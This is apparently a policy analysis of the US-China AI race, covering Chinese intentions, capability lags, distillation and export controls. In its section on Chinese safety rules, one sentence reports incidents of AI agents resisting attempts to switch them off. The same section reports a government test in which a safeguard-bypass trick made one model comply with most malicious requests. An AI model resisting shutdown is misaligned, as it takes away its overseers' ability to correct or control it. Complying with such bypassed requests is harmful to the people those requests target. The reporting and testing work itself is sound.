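Better information prevents a war only if it shows leaders that they were wrong to want one. It might instead show China that the United States really was about to gain a decisive advantage, and that China had three months left to prevent it. Leaders would also have to trust the AI's advice to wait. Kreps's argument therefore works best if both countries get good AI at about the same time, but the aim of a race is to get it first.

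### Whether a worthless lead could start a war

Many of these critics argue both that an American lead would bring little lasting power and that China might go to war to prevent it. These claims are hard to reconcile, because a well-informed Chinese government would have no reason to fight over a worthless lead.

These arguments may be compatible, because governments act on what they believe. Rendall and colleagues argue that a mistaken fear that the United States could destroy China's nuclear weapons might be enough to make China strike first in a crisis. Katzke and Futerman can't rely on this point, because their argument assumes that governments understand what superintelligence would do.

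Opponents of racing argue that one of two bad things will happen. If China can steal American research, it keeps up and the United States gains nothing by racing. If it can't, it may attack. This is a real dilemma, but the two dangers partly exclude each other, so a fair estimate can't count both in full. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 60% chance that China can steal enough to keep level, and a 10% chance that it attacks if it can't. Racing then has a 60% chance of gaining nothing, a 4% chance of causing a war, and a 36% chance of giving the United States a lead without a war. In practice, outcomes would also fall in between, with some theft, a shorter lead and a few acts of sabotage.

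The critics could also say that a lead matters little today but might be decisive during an intelligence explosion. That position is consistent, and it puts most of the danger of a deliberate attack later. Someone who accepts it needn't object to every American advance today, only to those that bring the explosion closer before the two countries have agreed how to handle it.

Racing has the worst outcome if China overestimates what an American lead could do, because the United States then risks an attack without gaining much power. The outcome is better if China underestimates it. Some critics of racing also say that China isn't racing to superintelligence, which weakens their warning about an attack, since a government that considers superintelligence unrealistic won't bomb data centres to prevent it. But Chinese leaders could change their minds, and an American drive for what Amodei called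 "robust military superiority" would give them a good reason to.

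## What China is trying to build

Many Americans who oppose slowing down assume that China wants to build AGI, as the American laboratories do, and that it would keep going if they stopped. Either assumption could be true without the other. Chinese leaders might want AGI badly and still halt work on it because they feared losing control. They might also care little about AGI and keep improving their models because better models are useful and make money.

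### What the official plans ask for

China's most comprehensive AI strategy is the AI+ Initiative, which the State Council published in August 2025. It mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence, according to Transformer. Like the Internet+ programme of 2015, it aims to spread a technology through every industry. Its most urgent goals are to boost the economy and ease the country's demographic problems.

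Officials measure progress accordingly. In early December 2026 the industry ministry announced that over 30% of large industrial companies were using AI and that Chinese firms had developed more than 400 models of humanoid robot, as the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa reported in *Основният сектор на индустрията за изкуствен интелект в Китай надхвърли 1,2 трилиона*. (The official figure for the end of 2025 was also "over 30%", so it tells us little about how fast adoption is growing.)

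Beijing sometimes puts other goals, such as protecting jobs, ahead of fast AI adoption. New State Council guidelines set out 18 tasks for using AI to create jobs and limiting job losses, according to 24 Chasa's *Китай публикува насоки за насърчаване на заетостта*. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, writes in *ما لم يفهمه الغرب عن سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي في الصين* ("What the West Has Not Understood About AI Safety in China") that Chinese courts have ruled for people who sued after losing their jobs to AI.

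China's 15th Five-Year Plan, from March 2026, mentions AGI only to say that the country will "explore" its "development paths". Transformer takes this cautious wording as a sign that the government hasn't committed to a particular approach. The Chinese term for AGI translates more literally as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests a tool with many uses more than a machine that matches human abilities. China's top economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. A country benefits from electricity mainly by using it well, and much less by getting it a few months before a rival.

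A secret AGI programme wouldn't appear in a public plan, but it would need an enormous amount of compute, and Transformer reports no concerted government effort to centralise China's supply. The national pool of data centres planned for 2028, which some people describe to The Wall Street Journal as a "national cloud", is slight evidence of centralisation. But linking hundreds of sites so that many users can share them is quite different from building one huge cluster to train a single model.

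A bigger problem with using these documents to show that China isn't racing is that people often compare what the Chinese government writes with what American companies want. This exaggerates the difference between the countries. The White House's Action Plan criticizes slow adoption at length, and White House AI adviser Sriram Krishnan has called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". Both governments spend much of their effort on getting people to use AI, while leading companies in both countries say they want AGI.

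### Money, staff and chips

American companies have far more money for pursuing it. Stanford University's AI Index puts private AI investment in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to one. These figures mostly cover outside investment in start-ups, so they miss much of what Alibaba spends from its own revenue and what DeepSeek gets from its founder's hedge fund. They also leave out the Chinese state, whose AI spending in 2025 may have been as high as $56 billion. Even with that $56 billion added, the Chinese total is less than a quarter of American private investment.

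Chinese laboratories are also short of people. At the end of 2025 DeepSeek had one-twentieth as many employees as Anthropic, according to Qian, and Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth of what American ones do. Of 100 Chinese-born or Chinese-trained researchers working on AI at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions six years later. Qian thinks Americans often mistake Beijing's stated ambitions for achievements.

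These figures reflect China's limited resources more than its goals. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that betting everything on scale wouldn't make sense for Chinese laboratories, which have fewer advanced chips and less capital. Spreading AI through industry suits China's strengths better. If that is why China favours adoption, its preference might weaken once it has more chips.

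China's reluctance to buy Nvidia's H200 chips is better evidence of what its leaders want, because here they had a choice. The United States allows some sales under licence, as VOA reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, but Beijing has held back purchases to protect its own chip industry. A government that expected AGI within two years, and believed that whoever got it first would dominate the world, would probably buy every chip it could.

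Beijing doesn't refuse American chips on principle, though. The Wall Street Journal reported that some of the state-run data centres that gave researchers cheap computing power after 2023 contained restricted American chips, which the authorities had bought from resellers with underground suppliers. The most natural explanation for the H200 decision is that Chinese leaders expect a long contest in which Washington could cut off the supply at any time. They may be planning to compete for decades without rushing to build AGI now.

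### The American origins of the race story

In "The Most Dangerous Fiction", Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall et al.).

Transformer gives several examples of Americans using the story to seek government money or lighter regulation. In 2017 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting facial recognition would leave American companies behind their Chinese competitors. In 2024 a website funded by Andreessen's firm said that a Californian bill requiring safety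 tests would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the White House's Action Plan, including in support of looser copyright rules.

The claim that China is racing could still be true even if the people making it profit from it. The critics are also less independent than they look, so their agreement is closer to one expert judgement than to three. The Transformer article is based on a paper its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh and others, and Rendall and colleagues also rely on Ó hÉigeartaigh's work.

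Rendall and colleagues add that neither country yet surrounds AI with the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. This is evidence against a Manhattan Project in either country, but much weaker evidence against a commercial race between companies that advertise their progress.

The story could also have been false in 2017 and become truer since, partly because Americans kept repeating it. Samm Sacks was in Shanghai for an AI conference when the White House published its Action Plan. She told Transformer that a Chinese participant at one meeting complained that the plan's opening line on "global dominance" made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

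### Signs that China is racing, or may start

The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they want AGI. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI was only a starting point and that the ultimate goal was artificial superintelligence. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a post on Chinese views of superintelligence, reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea".

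jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies are "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled", meaning that they take human-level AI seriously but not yet superintelligence. Wu looks like an exception. The distinction might not make much practical difference, since a company that builds a self-training model could set off recursive self-improvement without believing in superintelligence.

Chinese companies are also building large models. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, was the largest open-weight model in the world when Chen and Gu (2026) celebrated it in *China advances global AI governance on all fronts*, an article in the state-run Global Times. A larger model isn't necessarily more capable, but training one this size is expensive, and a company that only wanted to sell simple office tools would have little reason to do it.

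Some eminent Chinese scientists argue that AGI needs a body with which to act in the physical world. They include Zhu Songchun, who leads an AGI institute in Beijing, and Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner. If they are right, China's hundreds of humanoid robots are part of its pursuit of AGI as well as its industrial policy, and the lack of one giant training cluster is weaker evidence that China isn't pursuing AGI. According to 24 Chasa, the industry ministry plans to support work on advanced chips, fundamental algorithms and "world models", which learn to predict how their surroundings will change. These technologies would help factories but could also help to build AGI.

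China's leaders have taken a personal interest too. Early in 2024 many Chinese companies still relied on Meta's free Llama models, and the government's push that spring came partly from frustration at being so far behind. After DeepSeek's success, Premier Li Qiang told officials that China "finally has a model it can be proud of", according to The Wall Street Journal, and state support then increased further. When Xi met technology executives in early 2025, he told them that AI could determine how well China competes. He was framing AI as a matter of national rivalry, but competing well doesn't require reaching superintelligence first.

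Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's military, the People's Liberation Army, hopes to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. That could give an army a real advantage even with models well short of AGI. So China could be a dangerous military competitor even if Ó hÉigeartaigh is right about superintelligence.

Chinese officials talk about superintelligence more than they used to, but some of this is diplomatic courtesy. When Washington adopted "super intelligence" as its name for AI in general, China's Foreign Ministry replied that it "respects the U.S. formulation", according to ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Respects U.S. Move to Rebrand Artificial Intelligence as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). The scholar Jiang Yuhao criticized the new name in a Chinese policy journal, arguing that it does nothing about AI's failure to raise productivity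 much outside the technology industry, as reported in ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026).

More significantly, an article in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned in mid-November 2026 that during an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in so authoritative an outlet, according to jacquesthibs. The Chinese phrase can also mean a vaguer "intelligence burst", and some readers may take the article as the journal's own view and not a change of policy. The article didn't call for slowing down. A government that starts to take an intelligence explosion seriously might race toward it or try to prevent it, and one article doesn't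 show which China would choose.

### How China handles severe risks

Much Chinese AI regulation exists to protect the Party. Rules from 2023 require public generative AI to follow "core socialist values", and Samm Sacks writes that government reviewers mainly check whether models comply with censorship rules. In September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned that AI posed an immediate risk to the Party's hold on power (*China’s spy chief reveals growing fears over AI’s impact on communist party*, The News International, 2026). The columnist Catherine Thorbecke argued that Beijing worries less about rogue AI than about people using AI to tear society apart (*AI Armageddon looks different from China*, The Straits Times, 2026).

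But Chinese regulators also write about the dangers that worry American safety researchers. A national standards committee issued an AI Safety Governance Framework in 2024 and expanded its discussion of loss of control a year later. Samm Sacks describes a September 2026 report, linked to China's internet regulator, on risks ranging from attacks on power and transport to a catastrophic loss of control over superintelligence. The report recommends testing systems before release and monitoring them afterwards. It accompanies a new safety framework that China's main standards body wrote in response to recent incidents, such as AI agents resisting attempts to switch them off.

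Researchers in China have tested models for some of these risks. In July 2025 Concordia AI and the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published a framework for managing frontier risks, with "red lines" that no model should cross. The laboratory's researchers then tested leading models in seven areas, including cyberattacks, biological weapons, deception and self-replication. They concluded that none had crossed a red line, but the most capable models have improved a great deal since then.

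In some areas Chinese rules go further than Western ones. Samm Sacks reports that a regulation on companion chatbots, aimed at preventing self-harm and suicide, worried companies so much that some removed their AI agents from app stores. In September the Supreme People's Court ruled that makers and sellers of AI systems can be liable when those systems injure people or damage property. Liability gives companies a reason to be careful, but it can't compensate anyone for a catastrophe that kills most people.

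China's rules are weak on what developers must do and disclose before they release a powerful model. The governance framework is non-binding guidance. Through 2025, the leading American laboratories usually released their main models with detailed reports on dangerous abilities, while Chinese companies published much less. That makes it hard for outsiders to know whether Chinese companies tested their models thoroughly.

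Chinese models have done badly in some published safety tests. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested several models using a common trick for getting around safeguards. DeepSeek's best-protected model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models. The centre belongs to the US Commerce Department, which wants customers to choose American AI, and the models it tested are now old. Still, the gap is too large to be explained by a few borderline cases. Open weights make weak safeguards a bigger problem, because nobody can recall a downloaded model.

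So Chinese practice gives some support to the fear that a Chinese developer would handle dangerous AI less carefully than an American one, but not to the idea that nobody in the Chinese government cares about the danger.

### Two rivals that Americans misread

Americans have twice sped up a weapons programme because they overestimated a rival's progress.

In 1939 refugee physicists warned that Germany might build an atomic bomb, and Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt about it. By 1942 the German army had decided that a bomb wouldn't be ready in time to affect the war. German research continued on a small scale, while the American project grew enormously. Late in 1944 American investigators found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project once he learned that the Germans had given up, but nearly everyone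 else stayed, and the United States used the bomb on Japan.

The second misreading followed the Soviet launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, in 1957. American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have as many as 500 intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s, and John F. Kennedy campaigned for president on closing the "missile gap". In September 1961, analysts used photographs from new spy satellites to cut their estimate of the existing Soviet force to between 10 and 25 launchers. The United States was ahead, but it still went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

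In both cases Americans had good reason to worry about a hostile government whose work they could barely see. Better information came late, and by then their own programmes had supporters and purposes that no longer depended on the original fear. Companies and armed forces can gain from keeping such fears alive. Rendall and colleagues compare today's technology lobbying with past cases in which groups that had privileged information and stood to gain from competition exaggerated foreign threats.

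But two cases chosen because Americans overestimated a rival can't show how often they do so. Americans have also underestimated a rival. The Central Intelligence Agency thought the Soviet Union would most probably get an atomic bomb in 1953, but the first Soviet test took place in August 1949. The comparison with AI is also loose, because outsiders can download and test many of China's best models. They don't have to guess at Chinese developers' abilities the way American generals had to guess about Soviet missiles, though they can't learn the Chinese leadership's intentions by testing models.

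Despite American fears of a missile gap, the Soviet Union had only a small force of intercontinental missiles in 1961. It then built them rapidly and had more than the United States by about 1970. The force of 1961 was a poor guide to what Soviet leaders would do once they felt weak. They had several reasons for building more missiles, including their retreat in the Cuban Missile Crisis, so the American build-up was not the only cause.

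### What China would do under threat, or if America slowed down

The same could be true of China. Some of its security thinkers already see American policy as an attempt to hold the country back. In November 2026 Fu Xiaoqiang, the head of a think tank linked to China's intelligence services, accused unnamed countries of using their technological superiority to contain adversaries. According to Hoje Macau's *Segurança Nacional* (2026), he wants China to depend less on foreign technology, stockpile strategic materials and prepare for the worst. He didn't call for a race to superintelligence, but those preparations would make it easier for China to start one if its leaders became convinced that the United States was about to gain a decisive advantage.

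The best evidence for this, though limited, is that Beijing pushed its developers to move faster after the 2023 chip controls. Beijing was responding to falling behind in a valuable technology. A threat to China's nuclear deterrent would be far more serious, and nobody has seen how Xi would respond to one.

An American slowdown is a different case, because it would remove some of the threat. If China speeds up mainly out of fear, it might then relax. Yet several senior Chinese figures reject slowing down on other grounds. At a forum in Hong Kong in late 2026, Gao Wen, a member of the committee that advises the government on AI strategy, said that "development is paramount", according to Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. Gong Ke, who heads another AI strategy institute, said that evidence and market forces should set the pace, and not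 powerful people with vested interests. Beijing also sees some calls to slow AI as attempts to hold China back, writes Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*

A *New York Times* opinion article in November predicted that China would eventually panic about AI and clamp down on its own companies, and advised Americans who feared losing the lead to be patient. Global Times' *The real reason why US media is freaking out over China’s AI* ridiculed the idea. Global Times was unlikely to admit that a clampdown was coming, but the prediction is less absurd than the newspaper claimed. The Communist Party sees chatbots as a threat to its rule, and it has even more reason to fear an AI system that nobody controls. It can also act abruptly against a profitable industry, as it did in 2021 when it banned for-profit tutoring of children in school subjects and wiped out most of a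 huge business within months.

But the Party would have to recognise the danger in time. Officials in authoritarian systems often hide bad news from their superiors, as Soviet officials did after the Chernobyl accident. Even an honest company might have nothing to report. Xue Lan, a Tsinghua University dean who moderated the Hong Kong discussion, warned that developers may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits set for it.

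The premise that China would not slow down if the United States did therefore looks mostly right for ordinary AI development, which China wants for its own economy. It is much less certain for the most dangerous kinds of AI. According to Free Press Journal, even Gao would restrict systems that could exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals.

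## Whether American speed widens the lead

China will probably keep improving its ordinary AI whatever the United States does. Faster American progress therefore protects the American lead only if Chinese developers can't speed up just as much. American progress became much faster in 2024, so the measurements since then are a rough test of whether Chinese developers can match an American speedup.

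### How far behind Chinese models are

In July 2026 Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 beat the best Anthropic and OpenAI models in a comparison of how well models write the visible parts of websites. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported that the model had "all but erased" the American lead.

The British and American governments' AI testing institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, got a very different result when they tested the model's hacking skills. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used 41 recent flaws in software used by the Chrome browser. The leading American models turned an average of 20 flaws into attacks that could run any code on the victim's machine, while Kimi K3 managed none. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the leading American models reached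 step 28.5. Any single figure for the American lead therefore depends heavily on which skills it includes.

Epoch AI's average gap of seven months covers many skills. For each day since 2023, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese score so far and counts back to the release of the leading American model it matches to within one point. A Chinese model first matched GPT-4 in May 2024, 14 months after GPT-4's release. By the end of 2025, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, released that April.

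More recent tests often look at one Chinese model at a time. Even then, estimates of the lag can vary, as they do for GLM-5.2, which Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) released in June 2026. Z.ai placed its coding ability between two Anthropic models that were at most two months old. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) put it 3.4 months behind on a popular index of general ability. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found it comparable overall to an OpenAI model released six months earlier, but comparable at hacking to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released only four months earlier.

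UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the same month, also found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on 70 short hacking tasks. On longer simulated attacks, GLM-5.2 did only as well as a model almost seven months older. UK AISI also tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro and concluded that the two Chinese models were four to seven months behind the frontier. It had previously found that open-weight models released in the first nine months of 2025 lagged by six to 10 months.

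In May, CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on hacking.

| Measured by | Period or date | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023 to 2025 | Chinese and American models, general ability | 7 months on average |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | Open and closed models, general ability | 4 months on average |
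| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, general ability | About 8 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and American models, general ability | About 6 months |
| UK AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro and closed models, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 and closed models, hacking | 6 to 7 months |

### Why the measurements disagree

The estimated gap depends most on which tests are used. On the tests DeepSeek reported, V4 Pro looked about two months behind instead of eight. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results and included some that the public can't see. On a public set of hard science questions, V4 Pro scored 90% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On a private programming test, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

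Developers may tune their models to well-known tests, which makes the models look better than they are. Some public tests have also become so easy that they no longer separate the best models. GLM-5.2 scored higher than Anthropic's Mythos Preview on one mathematics contest, but Mythos Preview did almost twice as well as GLM-5.2 on CAISI's private programming test.

The measured lag also depends on the rule for deciding when one model has caught up with another. Epoch AI gets four months by counting an open model as caught up if, given the uncertainty in the scores, there is at least a 5% chance that it is better. If the open model's estimated score has to be higher, the lag grows to six months.

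The measured lag also depends on when it is measured. Suppose a Chinese model comes out four months after the American model it matches, and no better Chinese model appears for another three months. The lag is four months on release day and seven months just before the next release, for an average of 5.5. Tests of a new Chinese model measure the lag at its shortest, while Epoch AI's daily averages also include the period before the next release.

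American developers hold back some of their best models for safety or commercial reasons, so the true lead may be longer than public comparisons suggest. But UK AISI thinks its tests slightly understate what open models can do, because it didn't look for the best way to prompt them.

CAISI may have an interest in American models looking good, but British testers also matched GLM-5.2's hacking ability to the same American model, so that result doesn't depend on CAISI alone. The American lead in general ability in mid-2026 is probably between five and eight months, and closer to eight on unfamiliar tasks.

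### Open against closed is a different comparison

Several of these figures compare open-weight models with closed ones, regardless of country. This is currently a fair proxy for comparing China with America, because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open and the best American ones are closed. But Alibaba kept the weights of its Qwen3-Max private, and OpenAI, Nvidia and Meta have all released open models.

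The two comparisons used to differ more. In July 2024, the strongest open model in Epoch AI's data was Meta's largest Llama 3.1, so how far open models trailed depended mostly on an American company.

The lag between open and closed models could again diverge from the lag between Chinese and American ones. If OpenAI published the weights of its best model tomorrow, the open-model lag would vanish without any progress in China. If DeepSeek and Moonshot stopped publishing theirs, it would grow without China falling behind. In both cases, treating the four-month figure as the American lead would be misleading. Even today, that figure isn't directly comparable with the seven-month average, which includes the long wait for a Chinese model to match GPT-4.

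### From months to ability

The capability gap can grow even if the lag in months stays steady. The recent pace of progress on Epoch AI's index is roughly 15 points a year, so a four-month lag equals a gap of 5 points. Epoch AI found that progress became 90% faster in April 2024, so the earlier pace must have been about 8 points a year, and a three-month lag equaled a gap of only 2 points. If the lag went from three months to four, it would have grown by a third, while the gap would have grown by 150%.

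The measured gap between open and closed models hasn't grown like that. Epoch AI found an average lag of three months and a gap of about 7 points from January 2023 to October 2025. In early 2026 the lag was four months and the gap was 8 points. Much of the mismatch with the arithmetic comes from the generous rule for catching up. Under the stricter rule the lag is six months, which at 15 points a year gives a gap of 7.5 points, close to the measured 8.

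The gap between the two countries has varied much more. The table below uses scores from Epoch AI and measures each lag from the release of the most recent leading American model that the Chinese model matched to within a point.

| Date | Best American score | Best Chinese score | Gap | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | o1, 142.7 | DeepSeek R1, 139.7 | 3.0 points | 4.3 months |
| 24 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro, 161.7 | Kimi K2.6, 151.0 | 10.7 points | 6.6 months |
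| 16 July 2026 | Claude Fable 5, 162.5 | Kimi K3, 157.3 | 5.2 points | 5.4 months |

The United States appears to pull away in the first two rows and China to catch up in the last two. Single releases cause most of the movement. The gap was less than 8 points when Kimi K2.6 came out on 20 April 2026, and it grew to almost 11 three days later, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro. Each score is also uncertain by two or three points either way.

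The table doesn't show the lead lengthening much as American progress got faster. If anything, the lag is much shorter than the 14 months China took to match GPT-4, when progress was slower.

### How the leader pulls the follower along

Faster American progress may not widen the lead, partly because American research saves Chinese developers some work. The oldest way it reaches them is through publication. Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, in a public 2017 paper. American companies now publish much less about their best models, while DeepSeek has published detailed accounts of its methods, so some knowledge also flows from China to the US.

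A company that is behind can build on an open-weight model instead of paying to train one from scratch. Many Chinese companies benefited this way from Meta's Llama. Open weights help them less now that the strongest open models are Chinese, and American companies can download those models too.

A leader also helps its rivals just by showing that a method works. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model. It hid the model's full reasoning from users but announced that the model improved with more reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) and with more time to think. Other developers then knew what to try. DeepSeek trained R1 largely by rewarding correct answers to mathematics and programming problems, which a computer can check, and released it four months after o1-preview. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* contrasts those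 four months with the more than a year that open models took to match GPT-4. R1 scored above o1-preview on Epoch AI's index, but OpenAI had already released the full version of o1, which was still ahead.

A company cannot keep this kind of information secret while selling the product. To hide a breakthrough, it would have to keep the model to itself and give up the revenue that pays for the next one.

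People also carry knowledge between the two countries. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, used to work at OpenAI. But this movement has mostly favoured the United States, where most of the Chinese researchers Qian described have stayed.

Theft is harder to measure because successful thieves keep it secret. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets for the benefit of China. The files described Google's computing systems for AI, not a trained model. Stealing a model's weights would be far more damaging, since it could close the whole gap at once.

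### How much distillation explains

Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers and any reasoning it reveals, gets the most attention in Washington. Collecting this material is much cheaper than paying experts to write examples or finding good answers through trial and error.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models. It counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages under 700 exchanges per account, few enough for many accounts to look like ordinary busy customers.

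Anthropic attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek. Yet MiniMax's model from that month scored 146.8 on Epoch AI's index, and DeepSeek's model from two months earlier scored 146.5. DeepSeek may have copied other companies' models, and a few well-chosen questions can be more useful than many routine ones. Still, if distilling Claude were the main source of Chinese progress, MiniMax's model should have scored clearly higher than DeepSeek's.

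Distillation may also leave gaps in a model's abilities. The Decoder suggests this could explain why Kimi K3 did so badly at developing attacks. American companies block many hacking requests, so anyone copying their models would collect few good examples. Or Moonshot might just have spent less effort on hacking. Chinese models' weak results on private tests could mean that copied skills don't carry over well to new problems, but they could equally mean that the models were tuned to public tests.

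A company that distills another's model also needs a capable model of its own and the chips to train it. Blocking distillation would probably slow Chinese companies, but nobody outside them knows by how much.

### What is harder to copy

A chip factory can't be copied the way software can. The most advanced chips need extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print circuits with light of a very short wavelength. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, and it has never sold one to China. Chinese factories make AI chips with older machines, which need more steps and produce more defective chips. Engineers also learn much of the work by doing it, so a stolen blueprint wouldn't be enough. American developers also have far more capital, which can't be copied either.

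The difference in compute extends to training. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train. GPT-5, released in August 2025, took about 16 times as many, and xAI's Grok 4, released that July, took about 120 times as many. The estimates for the American models are speculative. Even GPT-4, released in 2023, took five times as many operations as Kimi.

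These ratios are far larger than the differences in ability. Kimi K2 Thinking scored 19 points more than GPT-4, and only 5 fewer than GPT-5 and 2 fewer than Grok 4. Better methods have made training so much more efficient that a follower can nearly match the leader with a small fraction of its computing power. Grok 4 also scored lower than GPT-5 despite using more compute, so having more chips doesn't guarantee a lead.

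But developers need chips for more than final training runs. They also need them to test ideas, most of which fail, and to serve paying customers. A developer that copies a working method can skip many of the failed experiments. If Chinese developers had to find the next method themselves, their shortage of chips would probably hurt them much more.

### What export controls have done

The controls have not stopped China from building models close to the frontier. After the controls began in October 2022, Nvidia responded with the H800, a chip with slower connections that met the new limits. Washington banned the H800 a year later, but DeepSeek already had the 2,048 it used to train V3, the model on which it built R1. Smuggling and renting chips abroad have weakened the controls further.

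The controls may have slowed China even though its lag shrank from 14 months to about four while they were tightening. China might have caught up completely without them. Controls also take years to have their full effect, because companies keep using the chips they already own. The estimates of training compute suggest that Chinese developers are short of chips, and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

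The shortage also gave Chinese engineers a strong reason to get more out of each chip. Their efficiency gains reduced the effect of the controls but couldn't cancel it for long, because American developers can read DeepSeek's papers and apply the same methods on far more hardware.

The December 2025 decision to allow H200 sales to China could have changed a great deal, because the H200 has more than six times the processing power of the H20, the best chip Nvidia could previously sell there. But Beijing has held back purchases, so the policy has so far added less computing power than it allows. Recent Chinese models are therefore weak evidence of what large H200 sales would do. If Beijing allowed more purchases, the effect on the lead might take a year or more to appear.

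The controls have sent more customers to Huawei, as supporters of chip sales warned, but factory capacity limits how many chips it can make. In the forecast that Anthropic cites, Huawei's computing capacity halves relative to Nvidia's between 2026 and 2027. If Nvidia's capacity doubled in that time, Huawei's wouldn't have grown. Chinese factories could improve faster than assumed, but the forecast suggests that the limits on chipmaking equipment may matter more for the lead than any single decision about which Nvidia chips to sell.

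### Would doubling the pace double the lead?

A simple model can combine copying with independent research. Suppose American models improve by g points a year. Chinese developers gain a points a year from their own research, and also gain c points a year for every point by which they trail, because there is more to learn from a leader who is further ahead. The gap then settles at the size where both sides improve equally fast:

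gap = (g − a) / c

Dividing that gap by g gives the lead in years. With invented figures of 15 for g, 6 for a and 1.5 for c, the gap is 6 points and the lead is 4.8 months.

| Invented case | Gap | Lead |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 6 points | 4.8 months |
| American pace doubles | 16 points | 6.4 months |
| American pace halves | 1 point | 1.6 months |
| China's own research slows by half | 8 points | 6.4 months |
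| Copying becomes a third less effective | 9 points | 7.2 months |

Doubling the American pace makes the gap almost three times as large but adds only a third to the lead. The lead in this example cannot exceed eight months (1/c years) however fast the Americans go, because a faster leader also gives the follower more to copy. Halving the pace of China's own research, perhaps by denying it chips, lengthens the lead as much as doubling the American pace does, and making copying harder lengthens it more.

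A large American slowdown would shrink the lead a lot, though. If the American pace halved, Chinese developers' own research would bring them almost level. That supports the weaker version of the premise, in which speed only has to stop the lead from shrinking. The result depends on how much China can do alone. If a were 1 instead of 6, the starting lead would be about 7.5 months, and halving the American pace would reduce it only to about 7 months. ChinaTalk's argument that China depends on following American work implies that a is small.

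The values of a and c are also fixed in the model, but American speed could change both. The Chinese government gave its developers more help when it felt they were falling behind, and more help would raise a. A breakthrough that needs enormous computing power could lower c, because Chinese developers would understand it but lack the computing power to use it.

Recursive self-improvement might lower c further. If an American company used its best model mainly to design the next one and sold access only to weaker versions, competitors would have less to copy. Faster American progress could then lengthen the lead, which it hasn't done so far.

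### Data that could settle it

The figures for 2023 to 2026 don't show that faster American progress has widened the lead, but they can't rule it out, because too much else changed at the same time. China's AI industry was growing quickly, and reasoning models turned out to be unusually easy to imitate.

A better test would measure how long Chinese developers take to match individual American breakthroughs. In April 2026 Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had seen. AISI's estimate that Chinese models lag by four to seven months came from matching them with American models released before those jumps, and AISI warned that it doesn't predict how long Chinese developers will take to copy the new abilities. By July Kimi K3 could complete the 32-step network attack in one attempt out of 10, while the two best American models managed six and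 seven. If Chinese developers need a year or more to close the rest of that gap, some kinds of American progress do lengthen the lead. Closing it in six months would match their pace on most earlier advances.

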